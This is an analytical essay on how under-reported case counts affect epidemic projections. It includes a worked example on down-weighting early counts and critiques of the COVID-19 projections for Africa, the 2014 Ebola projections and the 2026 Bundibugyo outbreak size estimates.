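The reporting rate cannot have fallen two-hundredfold in September. The model could reproduce the first signs of a slowdown only with a small k. The three countries had about 22 million inhabitants, so with a k of 0.0018 the modelled epidemic would run out of people to infect after at most about 40,000 reported cases. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that k stood in for safer behaviour, control measures and existing immunity. It improved their forecasts, whereas correcting only for under-reporting, with a fixed factor of 2.5 from another Ebola projection, did not. They conclude that k was identifiable, meaning that the data could determine it. That may be true once growth slows, but it doesn't give a value for ρ. Even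 with data up to 1 October, values of k from 0.001 to 1 could fit about equally well if other parameters changed too.

For diseases that circulate steadily, the argument is about scatter. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, show that ρ can be estimated in a simple model. Infections each week follow a Poisson distribution whose mean is a constant ν plus φ times last week's infections, and each infection then has a chance ρ of entering the count. The model has three unknowns, and the reported series supplies three numbers to solve for them: its mean m, its variance v and its correlation c from one week to the next. The solution is

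φ = (1 − m/v)/c and ρ = 1 − (v/m)(1 − c/φ).

For example, φ = 0.8 and ρ = 40% produce a variance 1.71 times the mean and a correlation of 0.52. With full reporting, a series with that correlation would have a variance only 1.37 times the mean, so the extra variance indicates that cases are missing.

But extra scatter can have other causes. Bracher and Held allow infections to be overdispersed and let each infected person infect others over several weeks. They prove that every such under-reported series has a fully reported counterpart with the same mean, variance and correlations. In 1,000 tests with random parameters, the fully reported substitute usually fitted about as well as the true model. They conclude that ρ has to come from outside the case series, and that analysts should repeat the calculation with several values of ρ.

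The two results don't contradict each other. Slater and Bebeziqi agree that ρ can become impossible to estimate with these additions, but object that the additions have no concrete meaning in the model. This objection is weak, because real counts are often overdispersed and few diseases have an interval of exactly one week between infections. Slater and Bebeziqi themselves advise against using the formulas for real estimates, since the results vary too much. They fit a fuller model instead, which still gets its information about ρ from the assumed amount of scatter.

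Rotavirus provides a rough check. For Saarland, a small state in western Germany, Slater and Bebeziqi estimated ρ at 27.4%, with a 95% interval of 20.8 to 35.6%. They call this roughly consistent with an earlier German study, which Bracher and Held quote as giving 4.3% for the western states, with an interval of 3.9 to 4.7%. The Saarland estimate is about six times higher, which is too large a difference to call consistent, though reporting there may have been unusually good.

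Adding other information is more promising than adding assumptions about scatter. Li and colleagues say the travel data and the large number of cities made it possible to estimate ρ in China. In simulated outbreaks, their method could distinguish a high ρ with weakly contagious unreported infections from a low ρ with more contagious ones. The estimate still depends on the travel data being accurate.

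Death counts can also help estimate ρ. Fadikar and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Chicago in which ρ rose from 60% to 85% and then fell to 80%. With case counts alone, the data changed their initial assumption about ρ less than their assumption about transmission, partly because the former was strong and centred on about 80%. Adding deaths narrowed the joint estimate of ρ and transmission. But they assumed, correctly for their simulation, that the death count had no reporting bias, which is seldom true in a real outbreak.

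## What wider early error bars do to a projection: a worked example

We can test wider early error bars on an invented outbreak, where we know the right answer. Infections start at 1,000 in week 0 and grow at 0.20 a week throughout. The reporting rate, ρ, rises by the same factor each week from 10% in week 0 to 30% in week 4, then stays there. An analyst has the reported cases for weeks 0 to 9 and wants to project the count for week 13.

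| Week | Infections | ρ | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 1,221 | 13% | 161 |
| 2 | 1,492 | 17% | 258 |
| 3 | 1,822 | 23% | 415 |
| 4 | 2,226 | 30% | 668 |
| 5 | 2,718 | 30% | 815 |
| 6 | 3,320 | 30% | 996 |
| 7 | 4,055 | 30% | 1,217 |
| 8 | 4,953 | 30% | 1,486 |
| 9 | 6,050 | 30% | 1,815 |
| 13 | 13,464 | 30% | 4,039 |

These are expected counts without random scatter, so any error in the projection comes from the change in reporting and from how the analyst handles it. The growth rate of reported cases is the sum of the growth rates of infections and of ρ, which is 0.47 a week until week 4 and 0.20 a week afterwards.

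### Two fits to the same counts

The analyst fits a straight line, ln C = a + bt, to the logarithms of the counts, choosing a and b to minimise

Σ (ln Cₜ − a − bt)² / σₜ².

Here σₜ is the standard error the analyst assigns to the logarithm of the count in week t. With σₜ = 0.1, the 95% error bar runs from 18% below the count to 22% above it. With σₜ = 0.5, it extends a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

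The variance of the projected logarithm for week 13 is

1/W + (13 − t̄)²/S + 0.1².

W is the sum of the weights 1/σₜ², t̄ is the weighted average week, and S is the weighted sum of squared distances from t̄. The first two terms cover uncertainty about the line, and the last covers scatter in the week 13 count itself.

| | Errors of 0.1 in every week | Errors of 0.5 in weeks 0–3, 0.1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
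| Growth rate per week | 0.317 | 0.227 |
| Weighted average week, t̄ | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Variance of the projected logarithm | 0.0198 | 0.0320 |
| Projected cases in week 13 | 8,260 | 4,760 |
| 95% prediction interval | 6,270 to 10,880 | 3,350 to 6,750 |
| Projection divided by the true count | 2.05 | 1.18 |
| Interval divided by the true count | 1.55 to 2.69 | 0.83 to 1.67 |

With equal error bars, the projection is twice the true count of 4,039, which falls outside the interval. Widening the early error bars lowers the projection to 18% above the true count, and the interval then contains the true count.

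### Why the second fit does better

The second interval contains the true count because the second line's projection is closer to it, not because the interval is wider on a logarithmic scale. Even with the first fit's narrower margin of error, the second line would give an interval of 0.89 to 1.55 times the true count, which still contains it. Giving the first line the second fit's wider margin would produce an interval of 1.44 to 2.90 times the true count, which is still too high.

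The projection improves because the early weeks have less weight in the second fit. Making a week's error five times as large divides its weight by 25, so the share of the total weight on weeks 0 to 3 falls from 40% in the first fit to less than 3% in the second. The second line therefore mostly follows weeks 4 to 9, when ρ was constant and reported cases grew at the same rate as infections.

The early error bars don't have to be right to reduce the influence of the early counts. At a reporting rate of 30%, the count in week 0 would have been 300, which is above the wide bar of 38 to 266 around the actual count of 100. The fit still gives that week little weight because the bar is wide.

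An analyst who knew that reporting had stabilised in week 4 could drop the earlier counts. The line then has the correct slope of 0.20, and the interval is 0.69 to 1.45 times the true count. Someone who knew ρ for every week could divide each count by ρ and use all ten weeks, which narrows the interval to 0.76 to 1.32. Wider early bars are a compromise for an analyst who distrusts the early counts but cannot correct them. If the early counts were sound after all and ρ was constant, the wider bars widen the interval only slightly, from 0.76–1.32 to 0.70–1.42.

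Wider early error bars improve the projection whichever direction the early bias runs. If ρ falls from 30% to 10% over the first four weeks, equal error bars give a projection of 0.49 times the true count, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.64. Wider early bars give 0.85, with an interval of 0.60 to 1.21. This is useful because Russell and colleagues found that the reported share of COVID-19 cases fell in many countries as the first wave grew.

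The analyst would have seen the problem in a plot of the first fit. The assumed errors were only 0.1, but the logarithm of the count is 0.33 above the line in week 4, and 0.30 and 0.25 below it in weeks 0 and 9. This bend could also mean that transmission slowed in week 4. For a short projection, the analyst doesn't need to decide which explanation is right, because the later weeks are the better guide either way.

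### When wider bars don't help

Suppose instead that ρ rises evenly from 10% in week 0 to 30% in week 9 and then stops. The logarithms of the counts now lie exactly on a straight line with a slope of 0.322. Any choice of weights gives this same line, because every week has the same bias in its growth. The projection is 1.63 times the true count whichever error bars the analyst uses:

| Errors | Interval divided by the true count |
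|---|---|
| 0.1 in every week | 1.24 to 2.15 |
| 0.5 in weeks 0–3, 0.1 afterwards | 1.15 to 2.31 |

Both intervals miss, and this time the plot shows no bend, so the analyst can detect the error only with outside evidence on ρ. If laboratories had kept expanding at the same pace, ρ would have reached 49% in week 13 and the projection of reported cases would have been exactly right. The estimated growth of infections would still have been too high by 0.12 a week.

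To be safe, the analyst might use errors of 0.5 in every week, including the projected week. In the original example, this leaves the relative weights unchanged, so the slope is still 0.317 and the projection is still 2.05 times the true count. The interval becomes five times as wide on a logarithmic scale and runs from 0.52 to 8.1 times the true count, or from about 2,100 to 32,800 cases. It contains the true count but is too wide for a hospital to use in planning.

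Wider early error bars also make the projection depend more on the latest counts, which are often incomplete. Suppose only 65% of week 9's reports have arrived and the analyst doesn't correct for this. The projection with equal error bars falls by 22%, while the one with wide early bars falls by 34%, from 1.18 to 0.78 times the true count. An analyst who gives early weeks less weight therefore has more reason to correct the latest counts for late reports.

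All these fits treat the weekly errors as independent, so they leave out errors common to several weeks. They use weekly counts because cumulative totals would carry each week's error into the next week's total.

### Uncertainty about growth raises the mean

Over longer periods, uncertainty about growth makes the projection lopsided. Suppose the growth rate has a standard error of 0.10 a week. After 12 weeks, the count will be 3.3 times the central projection if growth is 0.10 faster than expected, and 0.30 times if it is 0.10 slower. These two factors average 1.8, even though the errors are symmetric.

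If the error in the growth rate is normally distributed with standard error s, and growth stays constant for h weeks, then

mean / median = e^(s²h²/2).

| Weeks ahead | 95% range around the median, for s = 0.10 | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a factor of 2.2 either way | 1.08 |
| 8 | a factor of 4.8 either way | 1.38 |
| 12 | a factor of 10.5 either way | 2.05 |

At 12 weeks the mean is twice the median, and the outcome has only a 27% chance of exceeding the mean. With a standard error of 0.20, the mean would be about 18 times the median. An analyst who widens the error bars out of caution and then publishes the mean will therefore predict a larger epidemic, even though wider error bars are not evidence of one.

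For most readers the median is the better central line, since the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it. A planner whose costs rise in proportion to the number of cases may need the mean, but three months ahead the mean depends heavily on unlikely, very fast epidemics. Real outbreaks also slow down, so the highest projected counts may be impossible. The analyst should add a limit on growth to the model before quoting a mean that far ahead.

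### Influenza in La Gloria

The bias in the worked example also appears in more elaborate methods, including the estimates of the basic reproduction number, R₀, that White and Pagano (2010) studied in *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks*. In its simplest form, their estimate divides the number of new cases by the number one generation earlier. They prove that, as with the growth rate, a constant ρ leaves this estimate unchanged, while a one-time change in ρ biases it in the direction of the change. In simulated epidemics, they raised ρ from 5% to 50%, or from 40% to 90%, after 30 cases had accumulated, and found the upward bias they expected.

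They then turned to La Gloria, a Mexican village with an early outbreak of the 2009 H1N1 influenza. A survey of 1,575 of its roughly 2,200 residents had found 615 cases. White and Pagano asked how the estimates would change if the survey had missed other infections. They assumed that between 39% and 68% of the village had caught the disease, and spread the missing cases over the outbreak in two ways. In one version ρ was constant, and in the other it rose during the outbreak, so that most of the missing cases fell early. These are the medians of 1,000 simulated data sets for each assumption, with R₀ estimated from the first 16 days:

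| Assumed share infected | R₀, constant ρ | R₀, rising ρ | Growth per day, constant ρ | Growth per day, rising ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.42 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 58% | 1.43 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 68% | 1.43 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Without any correction, R₀ was 1.41 and the growth rate was 0.19 a day. If ρ really rose and 68% of the village was infected, the uncorrected R₀ is about a third too high. The error in the growth rate is much larger. Cases multiply by 14 in two weeks at 0.19 a day, but less than double at 0.04. A moderate error in R₀ can therefore make a projection badly wrong when R₀ is close to one.

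The growth rates are rough. Constant under-reporting should leave the rate at 0.19, yet one of the estimates is 0.15. White and Pagano also assumed the rise in ρ rather than measuring it. Their results show how large the bias could be, but not that the published estimates for La Gloria were wrong by this much.

In the simple version, the standard error of R₀ is the square root of the ratio of R₀ to the number of earlier cases. At ρ = 10%, multiplying the counts by 1/ρ before fitting therefore makes the standard error 3.2 times smaller, so a fixed multiplier gives false precision. White and Pagano state in their appendix that the unscaled counts give the smaller standard error, which contradicts this formula.

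### How the reporting rate affects precision

*Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* measures the effect of this false precision. To estimate each week's reproduction number, the study draws a possible value, simulates that week's cases, and keeps the simulation if it has at least as many cases as were reported. It then weights each remaining simulation by the probability that binomial reporting at rate ρ would have produced the reported count.

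*Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* compares this with two methods that use counts multiplied by 1/ρ. The test used 9,000 small simulated outbreaks, with reporting rates from 10% to 90%:

| Method | Average error of the central estimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates reporting at random | 26% | 94% |
| Simulates daily cases to match the scaled-up weekly counts | 27% | 75% |
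| Standard weekly formula applied to scaled-up counts | 31% | 64% |

The first two methods gave almost the same central estimates, so modelling the scatter mainly improved the intervals. Wider intervals were the right correction in this test because ρ was constant and each case had an independent chance of being reported.

The study also used data from the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to create two hypothetical series with the same underlying cases, one with ρ = 10% and the other with ρ = 90%. The intervals were on average 3.46 times as wide at 10%. This is plausible, because a ninefold difference in the number of reports would by itself widen an interval about threefold. Better surveillance can therefore make estimates more precise even if it only raises a constant ρ.

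In six further simulations ρ changed over time, rising in three and falling in three. The analysts gave the method a rough step approximation of ρ instead of its exact path. Its intervals still contained the true reproduction number more often than those of methods that ignored under-reporting. This supports using an approximate ρ for each period, as long as the steps follow the real changes. But the analysts treated the steps as known, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about them.

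### The 2020 projections for Africa

Pearson, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2020) projected when 45 African countries and territories would reach 1,000 and 10,000 reported cases in *Projected early spread of COVID-19 in Africa through 1 June 2020*. They assumed that ρ and reporting delays would stay constant and that no interventions would slow transmission. For each country, they started with the first reported cases, up to 25, and simulated 10,000 epidemics, discarding those that died out. Each simulated case caused two others on average, with a lot of variation, and the average interval between a case and those it caused was 4.7 days.

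They concluded that all 45 would probably pass 1,000 reported cases by the end of April and 10,000 within another few weeks. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 30 April shows that only ten had passed 1,000. According to WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 1 June, 22 had passed 1,000 and three had passed 10,000: Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

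Nine of the 45 countries reached 1,000 cases within their 95% intervals, a coverage of 20%. Sudan and Somalia only just did so. The Eastern Africa Standby Force's *COVID 19 Situation Report 2020* (2020) lists 1,365 cases in Sudan and 1,054 in Somalia by 11 May, when Sudan's interval had three days left and Somalia's had one. The other 36 countries all missed in the same direction, reaching 1,000 cases later than projected or not at all by 1 June. A bulletin on ReliefWeb (2020), a United Nations information service, gives 863 cases in Gabon and 522 in Equatorial Guinea on 13 May, three days after both intervals had ended.

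Pearson and colleagues had tested their method before publication and got much better results. They applied it to 39 countries that had between 1,000 and 10,000 cases by 7 April, and 31 of the dates fell inside the 95% intervals. But because the test included only countries that had already reached 1,000 cases, it left out every country where the epidemic was slow or reporting was poor. It therefore could not show how often the method would predict a date for a case count that a country never reached.

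The intervals were also too narrow because they left out some sources of uncertainty. They allowed for chance in who infects whom, but assumed the same average of two new infections per case in every country. The researchers tried an average of three in a separate check, which moved the dates even earlier. None of the intervals included uncertainty about ρ, and wider error bars on the first 25 cases would not have accounted for a possible lockdown.

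### Was it reporting or transmission?

Missing the dates doesn't by itself disprove the assumption of a constant ρ, because slower transmission would have the same effect. Ghana had 1,671 cases on 30 April. At the projected pace, a tenfold increase about every two weeks, it would have had more than 300,000 by 1 June, but WHO lists 7,881. For reporting alone to explain the difference, ρ would have had to fall about fortyfold in a month.

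Antibody surveys make a hidden epidemic of that size very unlikely. *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022*, a review of 965 studies, estimates that 3.5% of people in WHO's African region had antibodies in June 2020 and about 6% in July. An uncontrolled epidemic that doubled every four days would have infected most of the population by then. The surveys cover only some countries. Malaria may also cause false positives, but these would mean even fewer people had been infected. Most of the error in the projections therefore came from overestimating how fast the virus would spread.

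The assumption about reporting was also doubtful. Tanzania had 480 reported cases on 30 April and 509 on 1 June. By 1 June it had reported no new cases for 24 days, although WHO still classified it as having community transmission. A country that stops reporting cannot reach 1,000 reported cases, however many people are infected.

Less extreme interruptions were common. *Estimation of epidemiological parameters and ascertainment rate from early transmission of COVID-19* (Han, Bragazzi and colleagues, 2023) covers the first weeks of the epidemic in 54 African countries. In 13 of them, including Benin, Guinea and Mauritania, cumulative counts rose in steps, possibly because testing or reporting stopped and started. A projection from the first 25 cases is very sensitive to such interruptions because one batch of delayed reports can supply most of the data.

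Han and colleagues estimated ρ at 5.4% on average, with estimates ranging from 0.02% in São Tomé and Príncipe to 30% in Libya. These estimates are weak evidence because the researchers fitted a model with a constant ρ to early case counts alone, often from only 14 days.

Later surveys suggest that ρ was even lower and that it changed over time. *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022* gives a median of 82 infections per reported case in the African region for July to September 2020 and 153 for the following three months, which would mean ρ fell from about 1.2% to 0.7%. Both ratios are cumulative, so if they described the same countries, an even smaller share of the newest infections must have been reported. But the review uses whatever national surveys were available in each period, so part of the change may come from a different mix of countries.

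Pearson and colleagues also argued in the original paper that, with constant reporting, the number of reported cases is a useful guide to the pressure on health services. This can work within one country, but not across countries with very different values of ρ. A survey of six Zambian districts in July 2020 found 92 infections per reported case, according to *U.S. CDC support to international SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence surveys, May 2020–February 2022*. At that ratio, 1,000 reported cases represent 92,000 infections, compared with 21,000 in Addis Ababa, where the ratio was 21.

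Projections of total infections and deaths are harder to judge. The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa projected about 300,000 deaths in the best case, and 3.3 million deaths and 1.2 billion infections without interventions. *COVID-19 Pandemic Response and Research in Africa* describes such figures as "failed predictions of doom". But the larger figures assumed no interventions, and governments did intervene, so later counts cannot show whether they were wrong. The best case is hard to check against reported deaths because those are incomplete. Han and colleagues cite just over 170,000 for WHO's African region by May 2022, which excludes Egypt, Morocco and several other countries, as well as COVID-19 deaths that nobody attributed to the disease.

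At least one early projection of infections was probably too low. *The COVID-19 pandemic in francophone West Africa* cites a model that projected 22% of Africans would be infected in the first year. By April 2021, about 14 months after the continent's first reported case, an estimated 41% of people in WHO's African region had antibodies. Reported cases, by contrast, were far below the projections made in spring 2020.

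## Projecting when the size of the outbreak is unknown: Ebola in 2014 and 2026

The worked example began with ten weeks of reported cases, but early in an Ebola outbreak an analyst may have only the total suspected cases and deaths so far, and two or three patients detected in a neighbouring country. Totals published a few days apart don't make a usable series, because much of the increase may come from investigators finding old cases. The analyst can instead use the available evidence to estimate a range of possible current sizes for the outbreak, and project from each of them.

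If the starting size is eight times too large, the projection will be eight times too large however far ahead it runs, but an error in the growth rate compounds. From the same starting size, an outbreak that doubles every 7 days will be four times as large after four weeks as one that doubles every 14 days, and 86 times as large after 90 days.

### The 2014 projection

In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected the epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone for the CDC, using cases reported up to late August 2014. Their spreadsheet model, EbolaResponse, grouped patients by whether they were in hospital, isolated at home or in the community, or not effectively isolated. They adjusted the size of each group, the risk of transmission and the number of imported cases until, judged by eye, the modelled totals matched the reported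 ones. In the fitted model, a patient who was not effectively isolated infected 1.8 people on average, while a patient in either of the other groups infected fewer than 0.2.

Meltzer and colleagues suspected that many cases were missing from the reports and used hospital beds to estimate how many. From the reported cases, the model estimated that Ebola patients occupied 143 beds in Liberia on 28 August, but experts put the number at 320, based on the treatment units they knew to be operating. If the experts were right, there were 2.2 times as many patients in hospital as the model estimated, and presumably about 2.2 times as many cases as reported. Meltzer and colleagues used a correction factor of 2.5, and the model refitted with that factor gives 367 beds, 15% more than the experts' figure.

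The factor is a weak estimate of under-reporting because any error in the assumptions about hospital care also affects it. Meltzer and colleagues took the chance of going to hospital and the length of stay from an earlier outbreak in Uganda. If patients in Liberia stayed twice as long, they would have filled twice as many beds even with every case reported. But full units may have turned patients away, which would make the factor too low. The researchers also applied the Liberian factor to Sierra Leone.

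| Projected total, Liberia and Sierra Leone | Reported cases | Corrected by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2014 | 8,000 | 21,000 |
| 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | 1.4 million |

The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. That count includes Guinea, which the projection left out. Even so, the projected number of reported cases for January was more than 19 times the three countries' final total.

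Meltzer and colleagues described the gap between the corrected and uncorrected figures as the potential range of uncertainty about future cases. But the range from 550,000 to 1.4 million reflects only uncertainty about reporting, and most of the risk of error came from the assumed growth rate. Between the two dates in the table, the uncorrected projection grows 69-fold, doubling every 18 days for 16 weeks. With a doubling time of 30 days, 8,000 cases would have become about 106,000.

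The model had done well over two weeks. It projected 2,618 cases for Liberia on 9 September, compared with 2,407 reported, and 1,505 for Sierra Leone on 13 September, compared with 1,620 reported. This shows that growth had not yet changed much, but it does not test a projection that ran almost five months past the last data. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that about three months might be a more suitable limit.

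### An overestimate or a disaster averted?

Meltzer and colleagues projected 550,000 cases if trends continued with no further interventions and no change in behaviour. This was far too high as a forecast, but it can be read as a scenario that the response averted. They also calculated that the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December, and wrote that the higher figures would become very unlikely once the planned measures were in place.

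Help did arrive, and *Ebola in West Africa*, a CDC account of the epidemic, describes the model as key to a faster and larger response. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. It also cites an estimate that treatment units, community care centres and safe burials in Liberia prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. At a doubling time of 18 days, those cases would have grown to about 200,000 by 20 January 2015. This supports the second reading only in part, because the estimate of prevented cases also comes from a model of what would have happened without the interventions.

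The timing is harder to reconcile with the idea that the response alone averted a disaster. Eisenberg and colleagues' fits already showed signs of a slowdown in data up to 1 October, when most of the aid money had yet to arrive. A US tally from mid-September put donations at about $155 million. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) describes new beds arriving in December while incidence fell in many areas, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the beds from other changes.

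Behaviour probably explains part of the difference. Drake, Kaul and colleagues (2015) found in *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* that the outcome depended heavily on individual behaviour. In mid-October their model left it unclear whether even 99% hospitalisation at the planned capacity would contain the epidemic, but data from October and November considerably narrowed the range of possible outcomes. Some people changed their habits because of education campaigns, and others would have avoided sick neighbours and dangerous funerals anyway. It is hard to believe that half a million people could have caught Ebola without prompting such changes. The projection was therefore probably too high even without foreign help, although the response may still have prevented a very large epidemic.

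Under-reporting cannot explain the gap. Dalziel and colleagues found that the reporting rate in Sierra Leone rose during the following months. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015), published with the January update of the projection, gives new correction factors of 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone and Guinea, based on consultation with experts in the three countries. For Liberia, the change from 2.5 to 1.5 corresponds to a rise in ρ from 40% to 67%. An analyst who still used 2.5 in January would have overestimated Liberian cases by two-thirds.

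### Estimating the 2026 outbreak from deaths

On 5 May 2026, WHO received reports of severe illness and deaths in Mongbwalu, in Ituri province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* reports that a laboratory then found Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, in eight of 13 blood samples. Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks on 15 May. By 16 May there were 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026).

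Researchers from Imperial College London, WHO and institutions in Congo and Uganda estimated how many cases there had been by 27 May (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026, *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*). The official total was then 1,031 suspected or confirmed cases, including 240 deaths. It had doubled in a week, but nobody could tell how much of the increase came from new infections, so the researchers used two methods that do not need a case series.

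The first starts from deaths, as Russell and colleagues did for COVID-19, but without dated case reports. McCabe and colleagues give the formula in an earlier version of 20 May:

total cases = D × (1 + r/β)^α / f.

D is the number of deaths from Ebola so far, f the share of cases that are fatal, and r the growth rate per day. The constants α = 4.42 and β = 0.388 per day describe the time from first symptoms to death, which averaged 11.4 days in a 2012 outbreak of the same virus. The term in brackets accounts for patients who will die but have not died yet.

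In the main scenario, 30% of the 240 deaths were due to Ebola, which makes D = 72. With a fatality ratio of 33%, 72 deaths correspond to 218 cases. If the outbreak doubles every 10 days, r is 0.069 and the term in brackets comes to 2.07, so the estimate is 451 cases. Other assumptions give anything from 306 to 2,521:

| Assumption | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
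| Share of the 240 deaths due to Ebola | 30% | 100% | 3.3-fold |
| Fatality ratio, f | 40% | 26% | 1.5-fold |
| Doubling time | 14 days | 7 days | 1.6-fold |
| Estimated cases | 306 | 2,521 | 8.2-fold |

The largest uncertainty is how many of the dead had Ebola. Testing more bodies would have narrowed the range more than improving the estimate of the growth rate. The 95% interval for the main scenario, 396 to 511 cases, covers only chance variation in the number of deaths, not uncertainty in the three assumptions.

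A projection from any of these outbreak sizes has to use the growth rate used to estimate that size. Under the main scenario's other assumptions, a doubling time of 7 days gives 596 cases and one of 14 days gives 371. Four weeks later, the totals would be about 9,500 and 1,500. Starting from 371 cases and doubling every 7 days would be inconsistent, because the same number of deaths gives 596 cases when the doubling time is 7 days.

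### Estimating it from exported cases

The second method estimates the number of cases from infected travellers. In the version of 20 May, McCabe and colleagues counted two confirmed cases in Uganda among people who had come from Ituri. About 1,871 of Ituri's 4.39 million residents crossed each day, so a resident had a 0.0426% chance of crossing on a given day. If detection takes 10 days from infection, an infected resident has a 0.426% chance of being in Uganda when detected. Dividing two cases by 0.426% gives 470 cases in Ituri. If detection takes 20 days, the estimate is 235.

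By 27 May there were three imported cases, and a version of the method that also allowed for epidemic growth gave 945 cases (95% interval 196 to 2,274). Adding the neighbouring province of Nord Kivu and varying the doubling time raised the highest central estimate to 1,354. Counting only one of the three imported cases reduced the lowest central estimate to 282. Across both methods, McCabe and colleagues estimated about 280 to 2,520 cases.

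They concluded that the agreement between two independent methods supported considerable under-detection. The range supports this only weakly, because it runs from about a quarter of the 1,031 suspected and confirmed cases to two and a half times that number. If only 30% of the deaths were due to Ebola, many of the suspected cases probably had another cause too. The outbreak could then have been smaller than the official total, even though investigators were missing many real cases.

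The export method also requires that infected people travel as often as everyone else. McCabe and colleagues warned that at least two of the three imported patients had gone to Uganda for medical care. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, found that all 15 patients whom Uganda had confirmed as imported cases by 21 June had come for care. Because they travelled when they were ill, the number of ordinary travellers is a poor guide to how many patients stayed behind, and including these patients makes the estimate too high.

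A second problem makes it too low. In a March 2020 border survey, 65% of trips to Uganda lasted less than a day and another 26% no more than a week. Most infected travellers would have gone home before anyone detected the disease. Kim and colleagues calculated the effect of both problems. These are their results for Ituri with a median of 15 days from infection to detection:

| Imported cases counted | Length of trips | Estimated cases in Ituri | 95% interval |
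|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All long enough for detection | 460 | 114 to 1,193 |
| 3 | As in the border survey | 2,515 | 626 to 6,523 |
| 0, leaving out people who sought care | As in the border survey | 0 | 0 to 1,610 |

The last row is the most defensible, but it provides only an upper limit. A very small outbreak could have produced no ordinary travellers with Ebola, while a much larger outbreak should have produced at least one such traveller. The limit was between about 1,300 and 3,000 cases, depending on the provinces, types of traveller and delays. It assumes that infected people made ordinary trips as often as healthy people did. If illness kept half of them at home, the limit would double.

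The original export estimate contained two large errors in opposite directions, so its agreement with the estimate from deaths may be a coincidence and is weaker evidence for either. Without the export estimate, the lower end of the range for 27 May depends entirely on the estimate from deaths.

### Projecting from three possible death tolls

In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) made the CDC's projections in early June. They also had no reliable count to start from. On 24 May, Congo's public health institute reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so the researchers ran their model with assumed totals of 50, 100 and 200 deaths by that date.

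Each simulated outbreak began with one person who caught the virus from an animal. That person infected a random number of others, who did the same. The researchers kept a simulation only if it reached the assumed number of deaths by 24 May and had its first death by 24 April, and they ran simulations until they had kept 500. From 24 May, they simulated isolating 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of people with symptoms, after an average delay of two days, and assumed that isolated patients infected nobody. They then counted the cases up to 22 August.

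With 50 deaths at the start and 20% isolation, 85% of simulations reached at least 10,000 cases and 65% reached at least 20,000. With 70% isolation, only 6% reached 10,000. Large outbreaks were more likely when the simulations started with more deaths. With 100 deaths and 20% isolation, the share reaching at least 20,000 cases rose to 76%. With 200 deaths, 42% of simulations passed 10,000 cases even at 70% isolation.

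Under this model, not knowing the size of the outbreak is much like not knowing when it began. The median date of the first infection was 19 February for 50 deaths, 8 February for 100 and 29 January for 200. Each doubling of the death toll moved the estimated start 10 or 11 days earlier, about one doubling time. Mooring and colleagues say that starting from more deaths is also roughly equivalent to intervening later.

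### The assumed reproduction number

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reviewed the available models on 17 June. Its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) criticises the CDC projections for using a relatively high basic reproduction number, with a median of 2.51. An estimate from an earlier outbreak of the same virus in Congo was 1.37 (95% interval 0.85 to 2.02). ECDC concluded that the CDC might have overestimated the number of cases because of the high reproduction number and because the model left out people's efforts to avoid infection.

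The value of 2.51 was almost entirely an assumption. Mooring and colleagues state that fitting the model to the death toll hardly changed their initial reproduction number. Their supplement, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, cites reviews of various Ebola outbreaks for that initial value. A fast outbreak that began recently and a slow one that began earlier can produce the same cumulative death toll.

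The next table compares the two values. Under the CDC's assumptions, isolation with an average delay of two days prevents roughly 90% of a patient's transmission.

| Share isolated | Chance of at least 20,000 cases (CDC, 50 deaths) | New infections per case if R₀ = 2.51 | New infections per case if R₀ = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
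| 95% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new infection on average. At the CDC's reproduction number, this requires isolating about two-thirds of patients, but at the lower value about 30% is enough. The projection covers 90 days, or about six rounds of infection. With 20% of patients isolated, the number of new infections per round would grow roughly 75-fold over that period at the CDC's value, but only about twofold at the lower one. The largest of the three assumed death tolls is only four times the smallest. The CDC thus ran separate projections for the death toll, which was the less important uncertainty. Its simulations did vary the reproduction number, but half of the values lay between 2.27 and 2.82.

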